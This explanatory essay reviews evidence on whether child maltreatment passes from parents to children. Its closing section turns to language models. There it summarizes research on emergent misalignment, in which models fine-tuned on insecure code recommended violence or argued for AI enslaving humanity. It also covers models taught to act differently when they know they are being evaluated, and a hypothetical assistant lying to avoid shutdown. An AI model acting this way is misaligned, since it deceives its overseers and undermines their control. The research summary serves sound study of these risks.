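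Circularity weakens this argument. In both groups, 90% of the offspring reported at least one of the experiences the interviewers asked about. When nearly everyone counts as maltreated, the share of maltreated people with an agency report nearly equals the share of all people with one. Dividing the records by that "detection rate" was therefore bound to make the difference between the groups disappear. The parents' admissions are only a little more selective, since over half of each group admitted neglect on one scale alone.

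Such broad definitions also cover both mild and severe incidents, and agencies are more likely to learn of the severe ones. Suppose they hear of 60% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones in both groups. If 10 of every 100 comparison parents who admit maltreatment have severe cases, agencies hear of 6 severe and 9 mild cases, or 15%. If 42 of every 100 parents who admit it in the maltreated group have severe cases, agencies hear of about 25 severe and 6 mild cases, or 31%. These match the observed rates, though the example assumes that no family received extra attention.

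A fourfold difference in severity is a lot to assume. The difference would have to be at least twofold, and twofold would be enough if agencies heard only of severe cases. Each explanation therefore requires at least a twofold difference in either the agencies' attention or the severity of the harm, neither of which Widom, Czaja and DuMont measured.

Some of their other results help in judging which explanation is more likely. Closer watching should increase reports of every kind, yet reports of physical abuse were only slightly more common in the maltreated group, if at all. At an average age of 29, 4.7% of parents in the maltreated group said that a court had taken custody of one of their children within the past year, compared with 1.6% of the other parents, and the gap was similar at age 40. That fits greater severity, although courts act partly on what agencies tell them. Among people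 with at least one report, the average number of reports was about the same in both groups (2.6 and 2.4), which neither explanation would lead us to expect.

Thornberry and colleagues describe a study that relied less on agencies. Egeland, Jacobvitz and Sroufe observed 161 poor mothers and their children repeatedly, at home and in a laboratory. They judged that 38% of the mothers who had been maltreated as children maltreated their own child, compared with 7% of the other mothers. Including suspected cases raised the rates to 70% and 47%, so the ratio fell from about 5 to 1.5. One would expect this pattern if the groups differ mainly in severe maltreatment. The sample was small, though, and the mothers reported their histories from memory.

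Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim give the most direct reply to the detection argument in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (2017). They reasoned that if extra attention from professionals creates reports, those professionals must be the ones making them. For this attention to raise the number of reports by 50%, they would have to make at least a third of all reports, and for it to double the number, at least half.

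A study of national data on 825,763 American children already reported once looked for later reports that came only from mental health or social service workers. Of the children with a new report after three years, less than 10% had been reported again only by these workers. The study estimated that extra attention raised new reports among families receiving services by 4.5% after three months and by 1.8% after three years. It also reviews earlier work by Chaffin and Bard, which put the effect in a home-visiting program at 6% or less.

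Most of this evidence concerns the same children over a few years, whereas decades separated the two generations' cases in Widom, Czaja and DuMont's families. Attention would have to grow over those decades to produce a doubling, and it is hard to see why it would. The original cases went through the courts between 1967 and 1971, and child protection units did not exist until 1974, although many of the children were still minors after that and may have acquired files later. Attention may also reduce reporting. *The Effect of VoorZorg, the Dutch Nurse-Family Partnership, on Child Maltreatment* notes that professionals who are already helping a family sometimes report less, to protect the relationship or because they are already dealing with the problem.

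In Madigan and colleagues' 2019 analysis, studies with agency records for both generations found the weakest effects, with a *d* of 0.31, although the difference from other designs was not significant. If agencies' attention drove the link, these studies should have found the strongest effects. But the analysis's search ended in April 2018, and the Queensland and South Australian figures, which come from later papers, imply odds ratios of about 10 and 14, compared with 1.8 for a *d* of 0.31. Those two studies counted substantiated cases, so they are also open to a bias that a simple count of reports avoids, because a caseworker may take a complaint more seriously when the parent has an old file. Detection bias probably exists, but there is little evidence that it can double a recorded rate.

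### What faulty memory does to the link

Most studies rely on parents' memories of their own childhoods, but such memories often don't match observations made at the time. Baldwin and colleagues estimated the average agreement at 0.19 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means two measures agree no more often than chance and 1 means they agree perfectly.

If errors of this size are random, they make a real link look weaker. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 parents were maltreated, and that 30% of those 300 and 10% of the rest maltreat a child, which is a risk ratio of 3. If we apply Baldwin and colleagues' averages and treat the observations as the truth, 144 of the 300 report their maltreatment and 156 don't, while another 183 parents report maltreatment that did not happen. Of the 327 parents who report a history, 19% maltreat a child, compared with 15% of those who report none, so the measured risk ratio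 falls from 3 to 1.3.

The example exaggerates, because many of those 183 "false" memories would be real events that nobody recorded. *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited* (Nivison, Filetti and colleagues, 2024) reports much better agreement, a kappa of 0.56, when participants in a long-running Minnesota study described their childhoods in detailed interviews at ages 19 and 26. Poor agreement therefore isn't inevitable, though researchers had documented abuse in this sample unusually closely from birth.

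Memory errors inflate the link when they depend on whether the parent has maltreated a child. A parent under investigation may search the past for an explanation, or may have had a therapist who asked about it. Differences in frankness can also inflate the link when one parent describes both generations. In Madigan and colleagues' 2019 analysis, however, studies with one informant gave a slightly lower *d* (0.42) than studies with several (0.47). Their 2025 finding that studies collecting data only once have more maintainers does not contradict this, because franker answers from everyone would raise the number of maintainers without strengthening the link. Overall, faulty memory seems at least as likely to hide transmission as to create a false appearance of it.

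### Poverty, genes and other shared causes

Even a perfectly measured link between generations might not be an effect of maltreatment. Poverty can contribute to maltreatment in one generation, persist, and contribute to it again in the next. Widom, Czaja and DuMont matched their groups on neighborhood and social class, and their recorded ratio was 1.8. The raw ratios in Queensland and South Australia, where the comparison group was everyone else, were about 8 and 11. The countries and the thresholds for a case also differ, but much of the gap is probably due to the difference between poor families and families in general.

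British research by Sidebotham, Golding and colleagues, which Thornberry and colleagues also review, followed 14,138 children to the age of 6. Initially, a parent's experience of physical cruelty in childhood predicted maltreatment of the child. After the researchers adjusted for the mother's age, education, psychiatric history and a few other factors, only the mother's own history of sexual abuse still predicted it.

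Researchers can also adjust for too much. In Thompson's study of 220 high-risk families, the link disappeared after adjustment for the mother's depression, marital status and experience of violence as an adult. But childhood abuse can lead to depression, and depression can make it harder to care for a child. If transmission happens this way, adjusting for depression removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

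Genes could also produce the link without any effect of maltreatment. Suppose a man with a violent temper beats his son, and the son inherits the temper. The son may later beat his own child because of it, and might have done so even if his father had never beaten him. Matching families on class and neighborhood does not rule this out, and Widom, Czaja and DuMont acknowledge that they could not estimate the role of genes.

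Several study designs, including adoption studies, can separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* explains that adopted children who have no contact with their biological parents get their genes from them but their upbringing from their adoptive parents. If adopted children of maltreating biological parents grew up to maltreat as often as children raised by such parents, inheritance would be the likelier explanation. Widom, Czaja and DuMont excluded children adopted early in life, so their data cannot be used for this comparison.

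Another design compares the children of identical twins when only one twin was maltreated. Children are as closely related genetically to their parent's identical twin as to their parent, so both sets of children carry the same genetic risk on average. A higher rate of maltreatment among the maltreated twin's children would suggest that the parent's experience itself contributes.

Researchers can also compare ordinary siblings. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Genetically Informed Research*, which is about parental anxiety, explains that siblings share their parents, their home and on average half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing them removes many hidden differences between families. To study maltreatment this way, researchers need families in which a parent harmed one child and spared another. The spared child may well have witnessed the abuse, and the parent may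 have had some reason for singling out the other.

The genetic evidence at hand concerns outcomes other than parenting. *Causal and common risk pathways*, a twin study of maltreatment and later violence from a partner, warns that conventional studies may overestimate the effect of maltreatment because they can adjust only for the shared causes they have measured. It cites earlier genetic research in which maltreatment had a small effect on mental health problems beyond their common causes. If parenting follows the same pattern, an odds ratio of 2 from a well-matched study still overestimates the effect of maltreatment itself.

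### Where the dispute stands for each type of maltreatment

Journals are more likely to publish striking results, which can inflate a pooled estimate. Madigan and colleagues corrected for this in 2019 with a method that looks for an imbalance among small studies, estimates how many weak results are missing and fills them in. The correction changed two of their four estimates:

| Same type in both generations | Studies | *d* | *d* after correction | Odds ratio after correction |
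|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse | 61 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Neglect | 13 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Sexual abuse | 18 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Emotional abuse | 18 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 2.8 |

The skeptics' case is strongest for physical abuse, which the original idea of a cycle was about. The correction added 22 missing studies. Better studies also found weaker effects. *d* fell by about 0.05 for each extra point of quality, so five extra points would be expected to lower it by more than half of the average effect. Assink et al. also found the smallest effects for physical abuse, and none of Widom, Czaja and DuMont's three sources showed a reliable difference.

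However, a null result in one study does not rule out a small effect. An odds ratio of 1.5 is well inside the study's interval for agency reports (0.75 to 2.12) and just inside its interval for parents' admissions (0.67 to 1.54). Both camps can accept a small effect but not a large one, so they disagree less about the numbers than their conclusions suggest.

The evidence for a cycle is better for neglect. Widom, Czaja and DuMont found more neglect by parents in the maltreated group in agency reports, on one of the two scales that parents answered, and on two of the three that offspring answered. On that parent scale, 41.7% of the maltreated group admitted neglect, compared with 29.0% of the others, a difference that agencies' extra attention cannot explain. The parent is also usually the one responsible for neglect, so continuity here comes close to transmission. Poverty remains a serious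 rival explanation, because a parent without money for food, heating or childcare can look neglectful.

For sexual abuse, the evidence again suggests that the children of abused parents are at greater risk, but not that their parents abuse them. Madigan and colleagues (2019) list a parent's drinking or mental illness among the possible reasons. In Widom, Czaja and DuMont's interviews, about 10 parents in the maltreated group and 5 in the comparison group admitted sexually abusing a child, far too few to reveal a difference. For other types of maltreatment, it is also somewhat uncertain who did the harm. Of the 149 samples in the 2019 meta-analysis, the perpetrator was not identified in 34 and was specified only as a parental figure in 44.

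The source of information also matters more for sexual abuse than for any other type. Studies that used official records of the child's abuse gave a *d* of 0.59, while those that used questionnaires gave 0.04. Madigan and colleagues attribute this gap to parents filling in the questionnaires, since they often do not know that someone has abused their child. Closer attention by agencies to families they already know would produce the same gap.

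Langevin, Kern and colleagues (2023) provide a partial check in *Homotypical and Heterotypical Intergenerational Continuity of Child Maltreatment*, a study of 5,861 maltreated children in Montreal. Each child had at least one parent who had been reported to the same agency in childhood. When the mother had a history of sexual abuse, the odds that the child's maltreatment included sexual abuse were 1.42 times as high. Greater attention to known families can't explain this difference, because the agency already knew every family in the study. But caseworkers who knew the mother's history might have looked harder for sexual abuse. The study also has no comparison group of families in which neither parent had been reported as a child, so it can't show whether these children were at greater risk of maltreatment overall.

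Emotional abuse has the largest *d* in the table, and the correction did not reduce it. It is also hard to define, and agencies often miss it because it leaves no visible injury. Widom, Czaja and DuMont did not measure it, so its apparent link has not yet been tested by comparing agency, parent and offspring reports, as was done in the work that weakened the case for physical abuse.

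## What makes repetition more or less likely

Most maltreated children do not grow up to maltreat a child, even on the higher estimates. For physical abuse, researchers still dispute whether a history of it adds much risk. Many studies have therefore compared parents who repeat the pattern with parents who don't. These studies have found many differences, but researchers can rarely tell whether a difference prevented maltreatment or merely came with an easier life.

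### Support and therapy in the Minnesota study

The best-known protective conditions come from the Minnesota study by Egeland, Jacobvitz and Sroufe. *Insights into child abuse and neglect* (Nivison, Labella and colleagues, 2024) reviews the project's findings from more than four decades. The project enrolled 267 poor women who were expecting their first child and attending public clinics in Minneapolis. Researchers asked the mothers about their own childhoods only when the children were about four. About 40% of the mothers who described being maltreated as children were maltreating their own child, and the researchers suspected another 30% of doing so.

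Mothers who were abused as children but did not abuse their own children were more likely to have had emotional support from a non-abusive adult during childhood, at least six months of therapy at some point, or a supportive and satisfying relationship as an adult. Those who did abuse their children had more stress in their lives and were more often anxious, dependent, immature or depressed.

These findings rest on few people, because only some of the 161 mothers in the analysis had a history of maltreatment, and each side of the comparison probably had a few dozen members at most. The mothers also reported their histories from memory, and a woman who spent six months in therapy probably talked about her childhood for much of that time, which could change what she reports. The determination or stability that may have kept her in therapy could also have made her a better parent without it.

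The link with anxiety is puzzling, because earlier results from the same project gave little sign that a mother's anxiety, aggression or impulsivity predicted maltreatment. The mothers at higher risk were younger, had less education and support, and tended to see their baby as entirely good or entirely bad. How a mother and baby got along during feeding and play at three and six months also significantly predicted maltreatment. Perhaps anxiety matters mostly for mothers with a history of maltreatment. It could also result from the same troubles that led to the maltreatment.

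### Partners, warmth and violence at home

A British study by Jaffee and colleagues also suggests that relationships affect whether maltreatment is repeated across generations. According to King's College London's *Safe, stable relationships break the cycle of abuse*, the researchers interviewed more than 1,000 mothers about their childhoods and collected reports of physical maltreatment of their children over 12 years. Among mothers who reported severe maltreatment in childhood, 56% had a child who was also maltreated. The university says these mothers were up to five times more likely than others to have a maltreated child. If five is a risk ratio, the rate among the other mothers was about 11%. If it is an odds ratio, the rate was about 20%.

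Mothers whose children escaped maltreatment had more supportive and trusting relationships with their partners, less violence between the adults at home, and more warmth toward their children. The last two overlap with the outcome itself, since warmth toward a child is partly the absence of cruelty, and a partner who beats the mother may also beat the child. These mothers were still more likely to have had depression and to lack social support than mothers in families without any maltreatment, so breaking the cycle evidently did not depend on escaping every effect of a bad childhood.

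UAlbany's *Breaking the Cycle* (2017) describes a study by Tracy and Appleton that linked less violence in the family to a mother's social support and to a father's involvement during one particular year of the child's life. Here too, cause and effect could run the other way, since a father is more likely to stay involved in a peaceful home.

### Protection for everyone and protection for the maltreated

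A study that looks only at parents with a history of maltreatment cannot show whether good relationships reduce the risk for all parents or cancel the effect of that history. Suppose that, among parents with poor relationships, 30% of those with a history and 10% of the others maltreat a child. Good relationships might lower these rates to 15% and 5%, in which case a history would still triple the risk. Or they might lower the first rate to 10% and leave the second unchanged, so that a history no longer raised the risk. In both cases, the study would find less maltreatment among parents with good relationships.

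Thornberry, Henry and colleagues (2013), in *Breaking the cycle of maltreatment*, call the first kind of effect direct protection and the second buffering. Only buffering makes a condition a moderator. They tested for both in a study of young people from Rochester, New York, using a model of roughly this form:

log odds of maltreating a child = *a* + *bM* + *cS* + *dMS*

*M* is 1 for people with a history of maltreatment and 0 for everyone else, and *S* is the quality of a relationship. The effect of a better relationship is *c* for people without that history and *c* + *d* for people with it. Buffering therefore requires *d* to be negative.

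The design was unusually good. Child-protection records supplied both the participants' own maltreatment before age 18 and any maltreatment they committed from age 21 to 30, so nobody had to remember or confess anything. The study also counted only harm for which the participant was responsible, which makes it a measure of transmission and not just continuity. Of the 148 people with a substantiated history, 14.9% maltreated a child, compared with 6.9% of the other 563. At ages 21 to 23, the participants had answered questions about their relationships. An odds ratio below 1 in this table means that a better relationship went with less maltreatment:

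| Relationship | Odds ratio, people with a history | Odds ratio, people without | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with partner | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Satisfaction as a parent | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Attachment to own child | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attachment to a parent figure | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Support from a parent figure | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The first three effects were statistically significant among people with a history of maltreatment, and none were among people without one. But the last column shows that the two groups did not reliably differ, so the results don't establish that good relationships help maltreated people more. The estimates are very imprecise, because the first group's 14.9% is only 22 people and the analyses of partners and children left out anyone who had none. Thornberry and colleagues therefore report direct protection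 but no proven buffering.

Even the direct protective effect may not be causal. The study counted maltreatment from age 21, when participants were first asked about their relationships, so some may have felt distant from a child because they had already harmed that child. Relationships with parent figures made no reliable difference. A parent was the abuser in 88% of the original cases, so for many participants, being close to a parent may have meant being close to their abuser.

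*Safe, Stable, Nurturing Relationships as a Moderator of Intergenerational Continuity* (Schofield, 2013) pooled five prospective studies, four of them from the same special issue of a journal, and did find buffering. This doesn't really conflict with the Rochester result, because all three Rochester estimates for partners and children leaned toward buffering, and pooling can reveal an effect that one small study misses. By the paper's calculation, it would take 49 unpublished studies with no average effect to make the pooled result non-significant. That gives some reassurance about missing studies, but it doesn't show whether good relationships were the cause. Five studies are also very few to support a general claim.

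### Severity, discipline and depression

The likelihood of repetition varies with the original maltreatment. In *Intergenerational transmission of abuse*, Pears and Capaldi (2001) asked 109 parents about abuse in their own childhoods and, ten years later, asked the parents' sons how those parents had treated them, so the accounts of each generation's abuse came from different people. Parents who had suffered several acts of abuse and at least one physical injury or other physical impact were more likely than the others to become abusive.

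The link between more severe abuse and more repetition is only modest evidence that abuse itself has an effect. We would also expect this link if the most violent families pass on the most genetic risk or the deepest poverty.

Russotti and colleagues found something similar when they sorted 742 pairs of mothers and children by the pattern of maltreatment each had suffered. Exposure to several types of maltreatment was one pattern that persisted across generations, although the study measured continuity, not transmission. Dividing people only into maltreated and not maltreated hides the differences between these patterns, and may explain part of the disagreement between studies that recruited different kinds of families.

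Pears and Capaldi also expected inconsistent discipline, early parenthood and mental illness to be mediators, meaning that they carry the effect of abuse from one generation to the next. The mediators they measured did not account for the whole link. The consistency of the parent's discipline and the parent's depression and post-traumatic stress were also moderators, meaning that the strength of the link varied with them. The study covered 109 families, so these results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

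The hardships that follow childhood abuse don't necessarily lead parents to repeat it. *Parenting after a history of childhood maltreatment* (Chamberlain, Gee and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 1986 study by Altemeier of 927 mothers. Compared with the other mothers, those who had been abused were more isolated, had lower self-esteem and were under greater stress, but their children were reported to child protection no more often. Chamberlain and colleagues have low confidence in the study.

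### The MAOA gene

Caspi et al. (2002) proposed that a gene influences how strongly childhood maltreatment affects later behavior. They studied men in Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. Maltreatment predicted antisocial behavior, including violent crime, more strongly in men with a low-activity variant of the MAOA gene, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and related chemicals in the brain.

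Replications have had mixed results. In 2014 Byrd and Manuck pooled 27 studies and found support for the interaction in men. The same year, Haberstick and colleagues found no interaction in a large sample of American men. Interactions take far more data to detect than simple effects because the researcher is estimating a difference between two differences, each with its own error. The Rochester study had this problem. Early studies of single genes often had only a few hundred participants, and journals preferred positive results, so many of the interactions reported in those studies have not held up.

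The MAOA finding has held up better than most, at least in men, but it remains unsettled. It also concerns antisocial behavior in general. Violence toward one's own child is a narrower outcome, and neglect is a different one, so even a firm result would not show that MAOA affects who repeats maltreatment as a parent.

### Learning an act and performing it

The most obvious explanation for repetition is imitation, where a child sees a parent hit and learns to hit. *What Are the Mechanisms Underpinning Intergenerational Transmission of Violence Perpetration?* (Meinck, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 studies and lists imitation as one of five likely mechanisms, along with coming to see violence as normal, difficulty controlling emotions, social and economic vulnerability, and damaged relationships. Much of the evidence concerns violence between partners and violent crime, and only three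 of the studies dealt solely with child maltreatment in both generations.

Some evidence counts against imitation, which would predict a direct link between a mother's childhood abuse and the abuse of her child. *Disorganized attachment in infancy* describes research by Thompson that found an indirect link, through less supportive relationships and further violence in the mother's adult life.

In an experiment that Albert Bandura published in 1965, children watched an adult attack a Bobo doll, a large inflatable figure. According to the University of Texas at El Paso's *Albert Bandura*, one group saw the adult rewarded for it, another saw the adult punished, and a third saw no consequences. Macmillan's *Imitating the Actions of Others* adds that each child then played alone in a room with several toys, including a Bobo doll. Nobody told the children what to do. Those who had seen the adult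 punished copied fewer of the aggressive acts than children in the other two groups.

Bandura then asked every child to demonstrate what the adult had done, and gave them treats and stickers for each act they reproduced. The difference between the groups disappeared. The children had not watched the film again, so they must have learned the acts the first time, and those who saw the punishment had held back even though they had learned as much. Macmillan presents a chart of the results as evidence that children had learned more than they initially showed.

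Bandura's result contradicted an older theory by Miller and Dollard, who held that people learn by imitation only if they perform the act and are rewarded for it. The children in Bandura's experiment learned acts they had not yet performed. Reward and punishment affected whether they performed those acts, even when someone else received them.

Children who saw no consequences for the aggressor imitated the aggression more than those who saw a punishment, so children copied aggression even when the aggressor gained nothing from it. This is especially relevant to families, because a child whose parent is violent at home will often see no punishment follow.

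The experiment supports few further conclusions about parenting. The children hit a toy made to be hit, minutes after watching a stranger do it, and in the second phase an adult encouraged them. It doesn't show what they would do to a person, let alone to their own child decades later.

The distinction between learning and performing is still useful, and it resembles the distinction between capability and propensity in language models. Almost every adult knows how to hit a child, whether or not anyone ever hit them, so knowledge is very unlikely to explain why some parents maltreat their children and others don't. Studies of transmission measure performance. If a supportive partner or a course of therapy helps, it presumably changes what a parent does under stress, not what the parent knows about violence. A parent who has never hit a child may still be disposed to do so in circumstances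 that haven't arisen.

### What intervention achieves

Randomized trials can establish causes, unlike comparisons between families, because parents enter a program at random. Those who enter therefore do not systematically differ from the rest in determination, income or anything else.

The average result of the trials is discouraging. *A gloomy picture* (Euser, Alink and colleagues, 2015) pooled 27 samples with 4,883 families and found that programs to prevent or reduce maltreatment had an effect of *d* = 0.13. Correcting for publication bias, which added nine missing studies, reduced the effect to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Identifying Effective Components of Child Maltreatment Interventions* (van der Put, Assink and colleagues, 2017) found a larger effect across 121 samples, *d* = 0.29, and a similar check left it at 0.30.

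If 20% of families would maltreat a child when they receive no help, an effect of 0.29 would lower that to about 13%, an effect of 0.13 to between 16% and 17%, and an effect of 0.02 to a little over 19%. These estimates come from converting *d* to odds ratios.

| | Euser and colleagues | van der Put and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Study designs | Randomized trials only | Randomized trials and quasi-experiments |
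| Outcomes | Maltreatment | Maltreatment, harsh parenting, removal from home |
| All programs | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| All programs, after bias check | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Prevention | 0.05 (at-risk families) | 0.26 |
| Families already maltreating | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The two analyses almost agree about families in which maltreatment has already occurred, but they disagree about preventing it in the first place. Study design explains only part of the gap, because the randomized trials of prevention in van der Put and colleagues' analysis still averaged an effect size of 0.23. The wider outcomes probably explain more, since a program may get parents to shout and smack less without preventing the rarer, more serious acts that count as maltreatment. Euser and colleagues cite a program that improved mothers' parenting and reduced their distress but did not change how often child protection received new reports.

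Even the agreement on maltreating families calls for some caution. Euser and colleagues had only six such samples, totaling 423 families, and the advantage over at-risk families was no longer significant after they adjusted for sample size and publication year. Small trials tended to show larger effects, a pattern that publication bias would produce.

The content of the programs mattered more. In Euser and colleagues' analysis, programs that trained parents in specific skills had an effect of 0.37, whether or not they also offered support, while programs that offered only support had an effect of 0.03. This difference remained after the same adjustments. In one of the successful programs, Parent-Child Interaction Therapy, a coach guides physically abusive parents while they play with and discipline their child. Among families where maltreatment had already occurred, van der Put and colleagues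 likewise found an effect of 0.43 for programs that worked on parenting skills and 0.19 for those that didn't.

The poor result for support alone is some evidence against the idea that supportive relationships break the cycle. The result comes from 13 samples with 3,742 families, so small numbers don't explain it. A visiting nurse cannot replace a loving partner, and van der Put and colleagues found larger effects among maltreating families when programs included social or emotional support. Still, if support itself were a powerful cause, we would expect programs that provide it to achieve more.

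Effects can also fade. In a trial of nurse home visits in Elmira, New York, the visited families had 80% fewer cases of maltreatment than the control group while the program ran, but the difference disappeared in the two years after it ended. Other evidence on how long effects last is mixed. Euser and colleagues found no overall change in effects over time in the six studies that followed families more than once, while van der Put and colleagues found slightly larger effects of prevention in studies with longer follow-up.

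These averages don't directly show whether intervention breaks the cycle, because the programs mostly selected parents for being poor, young or already abusive, not for having been maltreated as children. Chamberlain and colleagues screened 6,701 articles for programs designed for parents with that history and offered during pregnancy or the first two years after birth, and found none. Several general parenting programs did touch on the parents' childhoods, and parents reportedly felt better afterwards. The therapy that the Minnesota mothers credited for their success, or that at least accompanied it, has therefore not been tested in a way that would show whether it was a cause.

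Finding parents for such a trial would also be difficult. Chamberlain and colleagues summarize a small survey in San Diego to which 89 expectant mothers replied, fewer than half of those approached. Thirteen reported abuse in childhood, and nine of them were interested in services for expectant parents who had been mistreated as children. So were 20 of the 76 who said they had not been abused, which suggests that some of them had been mistreated but did not want to say so on a form.

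## How harmful text can become a model's behavior

Researchers still cannot say with confidence how maltreatment in one generation of a family leads to maltreatment in the next. The effects of harmful examples are easier to study in language models, because researchers can choose the training text, repeat the training and inspect the numbers inside the resulting model. Harmful text can change a model's behavior in at least three ways. The model may imitate the text, act out what the text says about AI systems, or generalize from narrow examples of bad conduct to many other kinds.

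### Imitation

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text accurately, and some text is abusive. Suppose that 60% of replies in hostile forum threads contain an insult, compared with 0.1% of comments under bread recipes. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next. If a share *q* of replies contain an insult and the model gives insults a probability *p*, the average penalty is

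−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A perfectly trained base model would therefore produce insults as often as they appear in similar contexts in its training data, in 60% of its replies to hostile threads and almost none of its comments on bread.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to understand every character in a story. To predict the next turn of a forum argument, the model needs some representation of what each participant wants and how each one writes. A base model that couldn't imitate a bully convincingly would be worse at prediction, so training a model to predict text also teaches it to imitate abuse.

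A fully trained assistant can also imitate bad examples in its prompt. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment in which prompts with examples of bad medical or security advice led to misaligned answers on other subjects 2% to 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no such effect. The model's parameters did not change during the experiment, so the effect depended entirely on the prompt.

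### The chance of an act as a sum over characters

*PICLe* (2024) treats a language model as a mixture of characters, or "personas", each with its own weight. The probability of an act *a* after a prompt *x* is then

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *c*), summed over all characters *c*

In words, we multiply the chance that the model plays a character by the chance that this character would act in the given way, and add up the results. Take an imaginary coding assistant with three characters and invented numbers:

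| Character | Chance of being played | Chance of slipping a security hole into code | Chance of giving harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 90% | 1% | 0% |
| Careless amateur | 8% | 20% | 5% |
| Saboteur | 2% | 75% | 40% |

The chance of harmful advice is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.012, or 1.2%. The same calculation for insecure code gives 0.009 + 0.016 + 0.015 = 0.04, or 4%.

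Text can change either factor. Abuse in a prompt raises the weight of abusive characters for as long as it stays there. Descriptions of AI systems can change how the character called "AI assistant" acts. Demonstrations in training can change the characters' weights for every later conversation.

Such a sum can represent any behavior if it includes enough characters, so the formula explains nothing until we specify which characters the model has and what changes their weights.

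### Learning from descriptions

A model can also learn how to act from descriptions of a character, without examples of the character's behavior. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Berglund and colleagues first reported this in 2023. They trained a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant fact is in the training data, not in the prompt (the "context").

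Self-fulfilling misalignment would work in the same way. Text about AI systems that deceive their makers would make the program more likely to predict deception once developers cast it as an AI assistant. Suppose that, in the imaginary assistant, such text raised the helpful expert's chance of lying to avoid a shutdown from 2% to 6%. Because that character has a weight of 90%, the overall chance of a lie would rise by 3.6 percentage points, without any change in the characters' weights.

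Marks and colleagues started an answer for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about AI takeovers, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged it. The answer is good evidence that the content came from pretraining, but poor evidence of a propensity, because the model was given a sentence that assumed a secret goal and only had to name one.

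Descriptions can also teach conditional behavior. Marks and colleagues report an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model on documents saying that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added these annotations when it was told in the prompt, or could infer from it, that it was being evaluated. Training on descriptions of an AI that behaves well only under observation could presumably teach a model to do the same.

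The ability has limits, at least in older models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested whether models could identify a chatbot from its behavior, using descriptions they had seen earlier. It found evidence of this for one of three chatbots, in OpenAI's GPT-4o but not in the smaller GPT-4o mini. For text about AI in particular, the best evidence comes from the controlled pretraining study by Tice and colleagues.

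### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Demonstrations of harmful behavior in one area can lead a model to behave harmfully in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence or argued that AI should enslave humanity. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

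A journal version with more authors appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia's Japanese notice, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a particular set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how often such a model misbehaves on the kinds of questions the researchers planned to ask, because the eight questions were the ones that drew its worst answers.

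Two controls narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the broad misbehavior, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. In the other control, the assistant still wrote insecure code, but the user had asked for it for an educational purpose. The broad misbehavior did not appear there either, so insecure code alone is not enough, and the reason for writing it evidently matters.

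The character formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the imaginary assistant's training includes one example in which the assistant slips in a security hole that nobody asked for. By Bayes' rule, each character's new weight is its old weight times its chance of producing the example, divided by the example's overall chance of 4%. The expert falls from 90% to 22.5%, the amateur rises from 8% to 40%, and the saboteur rises from 2% to 37.5%. The chance of harmful advice rises from 1.2% to 17% (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.17), although the example contained no advice.

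Now suppose the user asked for the security hole, and all three characters would supply one on request 90% of the time. The example no longer distinguishes between them, so their weights do not change and the chance of harmful advice remains 1.2%. Real training adjusts parameters in small steps and does not apply Bayes' rule, but Marks and colleagues give essentially this explanation in words.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that certain instructions still brought out broad misbehavior in models trained on the educational version, so this control may not have removed the effect entirely. They also produced emergent misalignment from harmless examples in which the assistant professes odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Marks and colleagues describe a comparable result in which training on archaic bird names led a model to state that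 the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century. So the process requires only text that is typical of some character other than the usual assistant, and that text need not be harmful.

### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first widened the experiment by generating 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

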